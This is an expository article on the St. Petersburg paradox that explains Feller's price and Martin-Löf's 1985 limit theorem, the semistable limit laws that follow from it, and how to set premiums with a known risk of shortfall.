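# Martin-Löf's 1985 limit theorem and the St. Petersburg paradox

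## What is the St. Petersburg game, and what did Feller's price settle?

In the St. Petersburg game, Peter tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. He pays Paul 2 ducats if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if on the third, and in general 2^k ducats if it comes on the k-th. The average payoff is infinite, so the standard rule for pricing a gamble sets no limit on what Paul should pay to play, yet hardly anyone would offer more than a small sum. This mismatch is the St. Petersburg paradox. In 1945 the mathematician William Feller set a price for long series of games instead of single ones. In 1985 the Swedish mathematician Anders Martin-Löf found how the total payoff is distributed around Feller's price when the number of games is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

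### An infinite expectation

Under the standard rule, the fair price of a gamble is its expectation, the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 ducats with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise therefore has a fair price of 5 ducats.

Write X for the payoff of one St. Petersburg game. For the first head to come on toss k, the coin must land tails k − 1 times and then heads, which has probability 2^-k. The prize of 2^k ducats therefore adds 2^k × 2^-k = 1 to the expectation, whatever k is. The prizes have no upper limit, so the expectation is

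E(X) = 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ∞.

A quicker way to show that the game has no finite value is to suppose that it were worth x ducats. Paul has a 1/2 chance of getting 2 ducats at once and a 1/2 chance of facing the same game again with every prize doubled, which would be worth 2x. Averaging the two gives x = 1 + x, which is impossible for any finite x.

Every payoff is still finite, and most are small. Paul gets 2 ducats half the time and at most 4 ducats three quarters of the time. His chance of winning more than 40 ducats is 1/32.

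Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, first posed the problem in a 1713 letter to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Richard Pulskamp translated the letters in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Nicolaus used a die and prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin toss in 1728. The game is named after the journal of the St. Petersburg Academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). Daniel reports Nicolaus's remark that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats. Feller later doubled all the prizes, so the equivalent price in his version is forty ducats.

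Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both replied that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, so a sensible player values the game by the expected usefulness (utility) of its prizes, which is modest and finite. Nicolaus preferred to count very small probabilities as zero, though he admitted that nobody could fix where "very small" begins. Daniel also pointed out that Peter cannot pay more than he owns. None of these replies has ended the discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again, and that it is unclear why the limits of real banks should matter to an idealised game.

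Nicolaus had a different complaint about his cousin's theory. In 1732 he told Daniel that it was ingenious but did not "solve the knot of the problem". He wanted to know what one player owes another, in justice, for the game to count as fair, not what pleasure Paul would get from his winnings. Feller's price is an answer to that question without using utility.

### Why the expectation is normally fair

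Repeated play justifies using a game's expected payoff as its fair price. Let N be the number of independent games played and S_N their total payoff. If one game has a finite expectation m, then by the law of large numbers the average payoff S_N/N converges in probability to m. This means that for any positive margin, the chance that S_N/N differs from m by more than that margin tends to 0 as N grows.

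A seller who charges 5 ducats for the ticket with an expectation of 5 ducats collects 50,000 ducats from 10,000 sales, and the overall gain or loss will typically be around 500 ducats, or one per cent of the takings. With a million tickets, it will be around a tenth of one per cent. The seller may well lose money, but the loss will almost certainly be small relative to the takings.

Martin-Löf (2001) notes in *An analysis of two modifications of the Petersburg game* that this argument yields no price when the expectation is infinite. Suppose Peter charges a constant fee of 50 ducats per game. Even if he paid nothing for prizes above 2^51 ducats, the remaining prizes would have an expectation of 51, so by the ordinary law of large numbers he would lose money over a long enough series of games. The same reasoning applies to any other constant fee.

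The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus concluded in 1949 that a fee is fair if, with probability approaching 1, either party's net gain becomes small relative to the scale of play. Ordinary games meet this requirement with a constant fee, but the St. Petersburg game can meet it only with a variable one. Csörgő and Simons (1993) recovered Steinhaus's note for *On Steinhaus' resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*.

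### Feller's price

In *Note on the law of large numbers and "fair" games*, William Feller called the game fair if the probable loss or gain is of smaller order than the accumulated entrance fees. He proved that

S_N / (N log2 N) → 1 in probability,

where log2 N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N. Feller's price for a series of N games is accordingly N log2 N ducats, or log2 N ducats per game. A series of 16 games costs 4 ducats per game, a series of 1,024 games costs 10, and a series of about a million costs 20.

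Counting the prizes in a typical series shows where the logarithm comes from. In 1,024 games, Paul can expect about 512 payoffs of 2 ducats, about 256 of 4 ducats, and so on up to about one of 1,024 ducats. Each of these ten prize sizes contributes about 1,024 ducats, so together they average about 10 ducats per game. Larger prizes exist, but a series of this length will often contain none.

To turn the count into a proof, one can truncate the payoffs at a level such as N log2 N, which is high enough that they seldom reach it but low enough that the truncated game behaves like an ordinary one.

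The chance that a single payoff exceeds c ducats is less than 2/c, a bound that Stoica (2008) uses in *Large gains in the St. Petersburg game*. The chance that any of the N payoffs exceeds N log2 N is therefore less than

N × 2/(N log2 N) = 2/log2 N,

which tends to 0. So one may replace every payoff above the cut-off with zero, and in most long series the replacement changes nothing.

The truncated payoff has a finite expectation. Each prize of at most N log2 N still contributes 1 to the expectation, and there are log2 N + log2 log2 N such prizes, rounded down. The second term grows much more slowly than the first, so the mean per game is about log2 N when N is large.

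The last step is to show that the truncated total stays close to its mean. The expected square of a truncated payoff is the sum of 2^k over the prizes that the truncation keeps, which is less than 2N log2 N. The variance of the total of N such payoffs is therefore less than 2N² log2 N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a quantity differs from its mean by more than d is at most its variance divided by d². Setting d equal to a fraction ε of N log2 N gives a chance of at most 2/(ε² log2 N), which also tends to 0.

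The convergence is slow. For N = 2^20, a little over a million games, log2 N is 20 but the truncated mean is 24. The chance that some payoff exceeds the cut-off is still about 6 per cent.

The price per game rises with the length of the series because a longer series makes rarer, larger prizes more likely to appear. If Paul plays 2,048 games instead of 1,024, he can expect about one payoff of 2,048 ducats. This adds an eleventh prize size and raises Feller's price from 10 to 11 ducats per game. The higher price applies to all 2,048 games, so one series of 2,048 games costs 22,528 ducats, while two series of 1,024 games bought separately cost 20,480 in all, even though the coin tosses and prizes are the same.

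Feller thought little mystery was left, writing in his probability textbook that "the modern student will hardly understand the mysterious discussions of this 'paradox'". He had good grounds in one respect, because Nicolaus Bernoulli had asked for a price fair to both players and Feller had found one. It meets the same proportional standard as the price of an ordinary lottery ticket, provided the players agree beforehand on a long series. The formula is useless for short series. A single game would be free, and Peter could never come out ahead in a series of four games or fewer, since he always pays at least 2 ducats per game.

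### What the ratio leaves open

Feller's theorem concerns the ratio of the payoffs to the fees, which can be close to 1 even when the two differ by a large sum. In a series of 2^20 games, the fees come to about 21 million ducats, so an error of one ducat per game adds up to about a million ducats, or 5 per cent of the total. As N grows, an error of N ducats, or even 100N ducats, shrinks relative to the total fees of N log2 N. A price of log2 N + 100 ducats per game would therefore satisfy Feller's criterion just as well as log2 N does.

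Steinhaus's own proposal is a less artificial example. He fixed the fees for successive games in advance as 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 and so on. Half of the fees are 2 ducats, a quarter are 4 ducats, and so on, matching the long-run frequencies of the prizes. Csörgő and Simons show that the first N fees add up to N(log2 N + 2) when N is a power of two. For 1,024 games, Peter would collect 12,288 ducats under Steinhaus's scheme and 10,240 under Feller's. The weak law (a law of large numbers that holds in probability) gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

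A sharper proof cannot remove errors of this size either. Ma, Li and Hou (2018), in *Some limit theorems for weighted negative quadrant dependent random variables*, cite a classical theorem of Kolmogorov on the gap between the average payoff and the mean of payoffs cut off at N. The gap tends to 0 exactly when x times the probability of a payoff above x tends to 0 as x grows. In the St. Petersburg game this product stays between 1 and 2, so the gap does not tend to 0. When N is a power of two, the expected number of payoffs above N ducats is exactly 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent in a long series. Any such payoff is at least 2N ducats, so it adds at least 2 ducats to the average.

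Convergence in probability is also fairly weak. It means only that, for each large N taken separately, the ratio S_N/(N log2 N) is probably close to 1. Gamblers who play forever might want almost sure convergence, which means that with probability 1 the ratio approaches 1 and stays close to it. Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins showed in 1961 that the ratio does not converge in this sense. In the full result, as Stoica reports it, with probability 1 the ratio keeps returning arbitrarily close to every number from 1 upwards.

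The cause is the occasional enormous prize. The chance that game number N alone pays more than 10N log2 N ducats is at least 1/(10N log2 N). The sum of these chances over all N is infinite, and since the games are independent, this guarantees that infinitely many such payoffs occur. Each one pushes the ratio above 10, and the same holds with any other number in place of 10. Such jumps are very rare. Between the millionth game and the trillionth, the expected number of games that pay more than 10N log2 N is less than 0.1. If the largest payoffs are left out, the ratio does converge to 1 with probability 1, a result that Stoica credits to Csörgő and Simons. The failure matters little in a series of fixed length, but Feller's price does not protect Peter permanently if play never stops.

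More practically, a ratio close to 1 does not determine who is likely to win, since Paul could finish ahead nearly always, half the time or hardly ever. Feller knew this, and in the same note he constructed a game in which the expected loss is zero but the probability of a loss after N games tends to 1. According to Csörgő and Simons's *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* (2006), Feller's price favours Paul in roughly four out of five long series of St. Petersburg games.

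Odds of this kind depend on the centred average, S_N/N − log2 N, which is the average payoff less Feller's price per game. Finding them requires convergence in distribution, which means that for each number x, the probability that the centred average is at most x approaches a limit as N grows, even if the centred average itself does not. These probabilities do not converge as N runs through all the whole numbers, and Csörgő and Simons point out that no other way of shifting and rescaling S_N helps. They can still converge along a subsequence, an infinite selection of increasing values of N. (The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has no limit, but every second term is 1.) Martin-Löf chose the subsequence 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and asked how S_N is distributed around N log2 N.

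## What did Martin-Löf prove, and why is it true?

For a series of N = 2^n games, Feller's price is exactly n ducats per game. In *A limit theorem which clarifies the "Petersburg paradox"* (1985), Martin-Löf proved that the average payoff less this price has a limiting distribution:

S_N/N − n → W_1 in distribution as n → ∞.

W_1 is a random variable whose distribution does not depend on n. For any number x, the chance that Peter pays out more than n + x ducats per game approaches the chance that W_1 exceeds x as n grows. Raising the price by one ducat per game shifts this whole distribution by one ducat in Peter's favour. Martin-Löf restated the limit theorem in a later paper, as a special case of a result about the running total of the payoffs.

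### Counting the prizes

The limit comes from counting how often each prize turns up. A single game pays 2^(n+k) ducats with probability 2^-(n+k), so the expected number of such payoffs in N = 2^n games is 2^-k. The number k gives the size of a prize relative to the number of games, so k = 0 means a prize of N ducats, k = 1 a prize of 2N and k = −1 a prize of N/2. Each payoff of 2^(n+k) ducats adds 2^k ducats to the average per game.

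When many independent games each have a small chance of producing a certain prize, the number of those prizes roughly follows a Poisson distribution. A Poisson count with mean λ takes the value j with probability e^-λ λ^j / j!. In a series of 1,024 games, the mean number of 1,024-ducat payoffs is 1. About 37 per cent of such series contain no payoff of this size, another 37 per cent contain exactly one, and the remaining 26 per cent contain more than one. The mean number of 4,096-ducat payoffs is 1/4, and about 78 per cent of series contain none.

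The prizes of at most N ducats occupy n levels, from k = 1 − n up to k = 0. As in the calculation behind Feller's price, each level adds an expected 1 ducat to the average, which gives the n ducats that the theorem subtracts. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, here 2^-k, and multiplying the count by 2^k multiplies the variance by 2^(2k), so level k contributes a variance of 2^k. These variances sum to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. However long the series, the prizes up to N ducats therefore add an expected n ducats to the average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Nearly all of this variation comes from the few largest prizes, and the hundreds of 2-ducat and 4-ducat payoffs add little to it because their counts vary so little relative to N.

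Each level above N also adds 1 ducat in expectation, so the expected total from these infinitely many levels is infinite and can't be subtracted. It doesn't need to be, because a series has on average only one payoff above N, and most series have none, one or two.

Putting the levels together gives an explicit formula for the limit. Let Y_k be independent Poisson variables with means 2^-k, one for each whole number k, positive or negative. Then

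W_1 = Σ_{k ≤ 0} 2^k (Y_k − 2^-k) + Σ_{k ≥ 1} 2^k Y_k.

Suppose 1,024 games contain exactly the expected number of every prize up to 1,024 ducats. These prizes account for 1,023 games and 10,240 ducats. If the one remaining game pays 4,096 ducats, the average is 14 ducats and the centred average is 4.

The formula treats the counts as independent, although in a real series they must add up to N. We can make them exactly independent Poisson variables by letting the number of games itself be Poisson with mean N. The number of games then typically differs from N by about √N, which changes the total by roughly √N log2 N ducats. The average changes by roughly (log2 N)/√N ducats, which is about 0.02 for a million games and tends to 0 as N grows.

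### The proof by characteristic functions

The 1985 proof instead uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable Z is the expected value E(e^(itZ)), where t is any real number and i is the square root of −1. It exists even when Z has no finite mean, and it determines the distribution of Z. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions. If the characteristic functions of a sequence of variables converge to that of Z for every t, the variables converge to Z in distribution.

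Gut and Martin-Löf (2015), in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, adapted the original argument to a wider class of games. For a fair coin it starts with one payoff divided by N = 2^n. Its characteristic function is the sum of 2^-(n+k) e^(it2^k) over all k ≥ 1 − n. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals

1 + (1/N) Σ_{k ≥ 1−n} 2^-k (e^(it2^k) − 1).

For N independent games, one raises this expression to the power N. Subtracting n from the average multiplies the result by e^(−itn).

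The main step is to subtract it2^k inside the bracket at each of the n levels with k ≤ 0 and then add it back. The terms added back are 2^-k × it2^k = it at each level, or itn in all. The characteristic function of the centred average is therefore

e^(−itn) × (1 + (itn + g_n(t))/N)^N,

where

g_n(t) = Σ_{k=1−n}^{0} 2^-k (e^(it2^k) − 1 − it2^k) + Σ_{k ≥ 1} 2^-k (e^(it2^k) − 1).

For large N, (1 + a/N)^N is close to e^a as long as a²/N is small. Here a grows only in proportion to n while N is 2^n, so the condition holds. The factor e^(itn) cancels e^(−itn), leaving e^(g_n(t)). As n increases, g_n gains terms at the lower end of its first sum, but the term at level k is no larger than t²2^k/2, so the sum converges. If g is the limit of g_n, then the characteristic function of W_1 is e^(g(t)).

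This agrees with the count of prizes. A Poisson variable with mean λ has characteristic function exp(λ(e^(it) − 1)), so each term of g comes from one of the variables 2^k Y_k. For k ≤ 0, the extra −it2^k subtracts that variable's mean.

### What happens when the series doubles

The function g has a simple scaling property. Replacing t by t2^-m shifts all the levels by m places. The terms keep their form, except that m levels cross the line between those with their means removed and those without. Each of these levels contributes it, which gives

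g(t2^-m) = 2^-m (g(t) + imt) for every whole number m.

With m = 1 this becomes 2g(t/2) = g(t) + it. The left side is the log characteristic function of the average of two independent copies of W_1, and the right side is that of W_1 + 1. So the average of two copies has the same distribution as a single copy plus one ducat.

One reason for this can be seen by joining two series of N games into one series of 2N. Feller's price and the average payoff both go up by one ducat, but the spread around the average stays the same. With ordinary lottery tickets, averaging two equally long series would reduce the spread by a factor of √2. A longer St. Petersburg series never makes the average payoff per game more predictable in ducats, so Feller's ratio tends to 1 only because the price keeps rising.

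Csörgő and Kevei, in *Merging asymptotic expansions for cooperative gamblers in generalized St. Petersburg games*, credit Martin-Löf with first noticing this property of the limit. It makes W_1 semistable, meaning that the sum of 2, 4, 8 or any other power of two of independent copies has the same distribution as W_1, up to shift and scale. W_1 is not stable, because that would require the same to hold for every number of copies. Its Poisson terms have sizes ..., 1/2, 1, 2, 4, ..., whereas the average of three copies has terms of sizes ..., 1/3, 2/3, 4/3, .... Gut (2010), in *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game*, points out that this rules out a limit along all N, since any such limit would have to be stable.

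### Series of other lengths

The obstacle to a limit along all N is already present in a single game. The product x · P(X > x) equals 1 when x is a power of two, rises towards 2 as x approaches the next power, then drops back to 1. Fukker, Györfi and Kevei (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of the generalized St. Petersburg sum conditioned on its maximum*, explain that this oscillation violates a classical criterion of Wolfgang Doeblin and Boris Gnedenko. For payoffs with such a heavy tail, a limit along all N requires P(X > cx)/P(X > x) to converge as x grows, for every fixed c. With c = 1.5, the ratio is 1 whenever x is a power of two, because no prize lies between x and 1.5x. The ratio is 1/2 whenever x is 1.5 times a power of two, so it does not converge.

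The position parameter γ describes where N falls between powers of two. It is N divided by the smallest power of two that is at least N, so it lies above 1/2 and is at most 1. For N = 1,024 it is 1, and for N = 1,536 it is 1,536/2,048 = 3/4. In a series of N = γ2^n games, the expected number of payoffs of 2^(n+k) ducats is γ2^-k, and each one adds 2^k/γ ducats to the average. The table compares the two series.

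| Prize in ducats | Expected number in 1,024 games | Ducats each adds to the average | Expected number in 1,536 games | Ducats each adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.375 | 2.67 |
| 8,192 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.1875 | 5.33 |

In 1,536 games the chance of at least one payoff larger than N is 78 per cent instead of 63, but the smallest such payoff adds only 1.33 ducats to the average instead of 2. The difference persists in longer series. A series of 1.5 million games has almost the same pattern as one of 1,536, because each possible prize is twice the one before it, however large the prizes become.

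Martin-Löf's proof also covers these series. Berkes (2016), in *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox*, reports that Martin-Löf obtained a limit for every sequence of game counts whose position parameters approach a fixed value. With γN games in place of N = 2^n, the same calculation shows that the total payoff divided by 2^n, less γn, converges to a variable L(γ) with characteristic function e^(γg(t)). Dividing by γ gives the average per game. Feller's price for γ2^n games is n + log2 γ, so the limit of the centred average is

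W_γ = L(γ)/γ − log2 γ.

The limit is W_1 when γ = 1, and the scaling property of g makes it W_1 again when γ falls to 1/2. This makes sense, since a series of 1,025 games, with γ just above 1/2, hardly differs from one of 1,024, with γ = 1. As N runs from one power of two to the next, the limit law moves away from W_1 and returns to it, on what Berkes describes as a circular path.

In 1991 Sándor Csörgő and Rossitza Dodunekova proved that there are no other cases. The centred average converges along a sequence of game counts exactly when the position parameters converge, with 1/2 and 1 treated as the same point. Vardi (1995), in *The limiting distribution of the St. Petersburg game*, states the condition differently, requiring the fractional part of log2 N to approach a limit. Vardi also computed the characteristic functions and found that they are continuous but nowhere differentiable. But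 Csörgő and Simons note that the distribution function of every W_γ has derivatives of all orders, even though the prizes jump from one power of two to the next.

A gambler planning 1,500 games has no use for a sequence of game counts, and does not need one. Csörgő proved a merging theorem in 2002: for every large N, the distribution of the centred average is close to that of W_γ, with γ taken from N itself. The two distributions both keep changing as N grows, but the gap between them tends to 0. Csörgő and Simons give the rate. For any ε > 0 and all sufficiently large N, the two distribution functions differ at every point by less than

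(1 + ε) × (π/8) × (log2 N)²/N.

Without the factor 1 + ε, the bound is about 0.04 for 1,024 games and 0.00015 for a million. Csörgő and Kevei showed that the order of this bound is the best possible. They also derived correction terms that make the approximation very accurate even for very short series of games. The lack of a single limit is therefore no great obstacle to pricing, since one can look up the right member of the family for any N.

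The shape of these distributions depends mostly on the largest payoff in the series. Fukker and colleagues calculate that, in the limit as N grows through powers of two, the largest payoff is N/2 in about 12 per cent of series, N in 23 per cent, 2N in 24 per cent and 4N in 17 per cent. They also proved that W_γ is a mixture of simpler distributions, one for each possible size of the largest payoff, and that each of these has a finite mean. When γ = 1, the centred average has a mean of about 0.6 ducats if the largest payoff is N, 2.5 if it is 2N and 5.5 if it is 4N. Histograms of log2 S_N for 64 and 128 games have a separate hump for each of the bigger prizes. Changing γ changes the positions and weights of the humps.

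### Biased coins and Lévy's earlier result

The theorem also holds for biased coins. Gut found that the same proof works when tails has probability q and each further toss multiplies the prize by 1/q, as long as the number of games grows by a factor of 1/q at each step. Gut and Martin-Löf let the prize grow by any factor. If that factor is below 1/q, the expectation is finite and the ordinary law of large numbers applies. If it is above 1/q, the suitably rescaled total has a limiting distribution without subtracting anything, so nothing comparable to Feller's price appears.

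Much of this could have been derived fifty years before Martin-Löf's paper. In 1935 the French mathematician Paul Lévy considered random variables whose tail probabilities follow a power law multiplied by a factor that is periodic on a logarithmic scale. The St. Petersburg payoff is one of them, since P(X > x) is 1/x times a factor that repeats at every doubling of x. Lévy stated that the sums of such variables have a class of semistable limits. Berkes reconstructed the proof from other parts of the same paper and found that it replaces a fixed number of terms by a Poisson number. Lévy also explained how to pass from one sequence of game counts to another by raising the characteristic function to a power, which is how W_γ arises from W_1. In *Strong approximation and a central limit theorem for St. Petersburg sums*, Berkes later showed that a semistable process can approximate the running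 total S_N with an error only slightly larger than √N.

Lévy's 1935 paper does not mention the St. Petersburg game, although Lévy had discussed it at length in a textbook ten years earlier. The paper's argument is also incomplete for tails that fall off like 1/x, the case that includes the game. Lévy only sketched it and did not work out what to subtract from the sum. This omission is serious for the game because the missing term is Feller's price. Berkes shows that a standard truncation argument fills the gap, and that Lévy's own 1937 calculation for stable laws would have too.

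## What should Peter charge for a long series of games?

### The odds at Feller's price

The limit laws W_γ give the odds at any premium. At Feller's price, Peter avoids a loss when the centred average S_N/N − log2 N is at most 0. Csörgő and Simons calculate that this has probability between 0.2070 and 0.2073 for every W_γ. Peter therefore at least breaks even in about 20.7 per cent of long series, whatever their exact length.

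Short series are worse for Peter. In their paper on Steinhaus's scheme, Csörgő and Simons computed exact probabilities for up to 32 games, counting ties in Peter's favour. The table compares Feller's price with Steinhaus's schedule of varying fees (2, 4, 2, 8 and so on).

| Games | Feller's price for the series | Peter's chance of not losing | Steinhaus's fees for the series | Peter's chance of not losing |
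|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6.3% | 16 | 47.3% |
| 16 | 64 | 16.0% | 96 | 44.9% |
| 32 | 160 | 17.9% | 224 | 44.7% |

Steinhaus's fees look much better for Peter in the table only because the length of every series in it is a power of two. Paul pays 224 ducats for 32 games, 64 of them for the last game. If they stop after 31 games, Peter has collected 160 ducats and his chance of not losing is 20.8 per cent. In long series this chance ranges from 20.7 to 44.2 per cent.

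For even odds, Peter must charge between 2.58 and 2.61 ducats per game more than Feller's price, or about 12.6 ducats per game for 1,024 games. Csörgő and Simons doubt that this would satisfy him, because Paul's possible winnings are unlimited and Peter's are not. Every game pays at least 2 ducats, so at a price of 12.6 ducats Peter can never gain more than 10.6 per game, and he will rarely get close. Martin-Löf showed in 1985 that the chance of W_1 falling below −x is at most e^(−x²/4). In a long series, Peter's chance of gaining more than 6.6 ducats per game is therefore less than 2 per cent. Paul's chance of gaining that much is about 20 per cent.

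Csörgő and Simons suggest that the players first agree on a probability p, greater than one half, that Peter will not lose. The premium is then log2 N plus the p-quantile of W_γ, the number that W_γ stays below with probability p. For p close to 1, the quantile depends on the far right tail of the limit law.

### A premium with a known risk

The tail follows from the scaling property g(t2^-m) = 2^-m (g(t) + imt), where g is the logarithm of the characteristic function of W_1. Subtracting m from W_1 and dividing by 2^m therefore gives a variable with characteristic function

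E exp(it(W_1 − m)/2^m) = exp(2^-m g(t)) ≈ 1 + 2^-m g(t) for large m.

In the Poisson formula for W_1, multiplying g by 2^-m makes every prize 2^m times rarer. When prizes are that rare, the rescaled variable is nearly always close to 0 and exceeds a positive number x essentially only when one large prize occurs, so its chance of exceeding x is about 2^-m times the expected number of prizes in W_1 that add more than x ducats to the average.

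For x between 1 and 2, the prizes that count are those that add 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their expected numbers sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The shift by m is negligible next to 2^m, so

P(W_1 > x2^m) ≈ 2^-m for 1 < x < 2.

For x just below 1, the prize that adds exactly 1 ducat also counts, so the probability is about 2 × 2^-m. The tail therefore falls in steps, halving at each power of two and staying nearly flat in between.

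Martin-Löf's rule sets the premium for N = 2^n games at n + 2^m ducats per game, which is Feller's price plus a surcharge of 2^m. This puts the surcharge on the edge of a step, where the estimate above is too coarse. Berkes, Györfi and Kevei (2015), in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, credit Martin-Löf's 1985 paper with a sharper formula. For fixed y and large m,

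P(W_1 > 2^m + y) ≈ 2^-m (1 + P(W_1 > y)).

The two terms correspond to two ways the centred average can exceed 2^m + y. In the first, some payoff is larger than N2^m ducats, which has probability about 2^-m and is enough by itself. In the second, one payoff equals N2^m ducats, which also has probability about 2^-m. That payoff only equals the whole surcharge, so the centred average of the other games must exceed y. Removing one payoff hardly affects the others, so this happens with probability P(W_1 > y).

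For Martin-Löf's rule, y is 0 and P(W_1 > 0) is 0.793, the chance that Paul wins at Feller's price. The shortfall probability is therefore about 1.793 × 2^-m, which agrees with the 1.8 × 2^-m that Stoica reports.

Suppose Peter sells a series of 1,024 games and takes m = 7. The premium is 10 + 128 = 138 ducats per game, compared with Feller's 10, and Peter collects 141,312 ducats. The formula puts the shortfall probability at 1.4 per cent. A direct count confirms it:

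- The expected number of payoffs above 131,072 ducats is 1/128. Any such payoff is at least 262,144 ducats, which is more than Peter has collected. This contributes about 0.78 per cent.
- The expected number of payoffs of exactly 131,072 ducats is also 1/128. Such a payoff leaves 10,240 ducats for the other 1,023 games, and they cost more than that about 79 per cent of the time. This contributes another 0.62 per cent.

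Because the tail has steps, some increases in the premium reduce Peter's risk much more than others. Raising the premium by 20 ducats, to 158, lowers the shortfall probability from 1.4 to about 0.85 per cent, because a payoff of 131,072 ducats then seldom causes a shortfall. Adding a further 92 ducats lowers it only to about 0.8 per cent. Peter does best to charge slightly more than the rule prescribes, or else to go past the next power of two.

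For series of other lengths, the steps fall in different places, but their size stays within the same limits. Berkes and colleagues show that for every position parameter γ, the product x · P(W_γ > x) oscillates between 1 and 2 as x grows. If Peter adds a large surcharge of x ducats per game, the probability of a shortfall is therefore between about 1/x and 2/x, so he has to roughly double the surcharge to halve the risk.

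For a given risk, the surcharge is the same however long the series. With m = 7 it is 128 ducats per game, whether Peter offers a thousand games or a trillion. Feller's price grows so slowly that it is only 20 ducats per game for a million games, and the surcharge raises that to 148. The surcharge falls to a tenth of Feller's price only when log2 N reaches 1,280, which means a series of 2^1280 games, or about 10^385. Both premiums satisfy the weak law. But over any long series that people could play, Peter has a 79 per cent chance of losing money at Feller's price and a 1 or 2 per cent chance at the higher premium, so the weak law is of little use for setting a safe price.

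### How one payoff causes a shortfall

With a large surcharge, nearly every shortfall comes from a single payoff. Fukker and colleagues found that if the largest payoff in a series of N games is far larger than N, it almost certainly occurs only once. If it is also far larger than N log2 N, it makes up nearly the whole total. In the series of 1,024 games, a payoff of 131,072 ducats typically accounts for about nine tenths of the total Peter pays.

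Berkes and colleagues studied the trimmed sum, which is the total without the largest payoff, and found that the tail of its limit law falls off like 1/x² instead of 1/x. If Peter did not have to pay the largest prize in the 1,024 games, a premium of 138 ducats would be too low in only about 0.01 per cent of series. So in more than 99 per cent of shortfalls, the premiums would have covered the other 1,023 payoffs.

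They also proved a version for a fixed number of games, N. As x grows, the ratio of the probability that S_N exceeds x to the probability that the largest payoff exceeds x approaches 1, provided x stays away from values just above a power of two. If x is 2^j + y for a fixed y, the ratio instead approaches 1 + P(S_{N−1} > y) as j grows. The extra term arises because a largest payoff of exactly 2^j ducats still brings the total above x if the other games pay more than y in total. The 0.793 in Martin-Löf's rule has the same cause.

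The premium limits the chance of a shortfall, but Peter's expected shortfall is infinite at any premium. Csörgő and Simons point out that every W_γ has an infinite mean. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes far above the safety margin adds about 1 ducat per game to the expected shortfall. The infinite mean again comes from the largest payoff, since Berkes and colleagues show that the trimmed limit has a finite mean.

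If Peter charges a premium of 138 ducats per game for 1,024 games, the largest payoff is 131,072 ducats in about 44 per cent of shortfalls, and in most of these he loses only a few ducats per game. In another 28 per cent, the largest payoff is 262,144 ducats and Peter typically owes nearly twice what he collected. In the remaining 28 per cent, he owes nearly four times what he collected, or more. Doubling the surcharge would halve the number of shortfalls, but those that remained would be about twice as large.

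### Doubling the stakes with limited or borrowed money

Martin-Löf later considered the game from Paul's side, with Paul financing his own bets. Paul stakes 1 ducat on heads and doubles the stake after every tail. If heads first comes on toss T, he has staked 2^T − 1 ducats and receives 2^T, so he gains exactly 1 ducat. The coin eventually lands heads with probability 1, so Paul is almost sure to make this gain if he has unlimited funds at no cost. Martin-Löf removed each of these assumptions in turn.

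If Paul can afford only c stakes, which total 2^c − 1 ducats, he gains 1 ducat with probability 1 − 2^-c and loses 2^c − 1 ducats with probability 2^-c, so his expected gain is zero. Suppose he sets his winnings aside and repeats the attempt until he loses his capital. In a 2001 report, Martin-Löf proved that, as c grows, Paul's total net gain divided by 2^c converges in distribution to X − 1, where X is exponential with mean 1.

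With c = 10, Paul risks 1,023 ducats and makes 1,023 successful attempts on average before he loses the money. He is certain to lose this capital eventually, but with probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent, he will have won more than 1,023 ducats by then. His chance of finishing more than 1,024 ducats ahead is about 14 per cent. Gut and Martin-Löf found the same shifted exponential law, apart from a scale factor, for biased coins and for prizes that grow faster.

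In the second variant, Paul can borrow as much as he likes but pays interest, so a ducat due k tosses from now is worth r^k today, for some r below 1. The payoff of a single ordinary game then has present value (2r)^T, whose expectation is finite and equals r + r² + r³ + ... = r/(1 − r). In a numerical example, Martin-Löf takes interest of 4.46 per cent a year and one round a day, which makes 1 − r about 2^-13. If each round is treated as one toss, the expected present value of a single game is about 8,191 ducats.

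Let V be the present value of all the payoffs in an endless sequence of games. Martin-Löf writes r as e^(−a/N), with N = 2^n and a between 1 and 2, and lets the interest rate tend to zero. V/N − n/(2a) then converges in distribution to a variable U that closely resembles W_1. The logarithm of its characteristic function satisfies the same kind of scaling identity, so the same argument yields the tail. For 1 ≤ x < 2,

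2^m P(U > x2^m + m/(2a)) → (2 ln 2 − ln x)/(2a) as m → ∞.

This tail has no steps because discounting reduces each prize according to when it is due, and the present values therefore fill the gaps between the powers of two.

The formula gives a single premium, paid at the start, for all future games. With Martin-Löf's interest rate, n is 13 and a is 1. Taking m = 6 and x = 1 gives a premium of about 600,000 ducats and a shortfall probability of about 1.1 per cent. Interest makes the expected present value of the payoffs finite, but it is still far higher than the premium, at about 1/(2(1 − r)²), or 33.5 million ducats. Most of that value comes from prizes that almost never occur.

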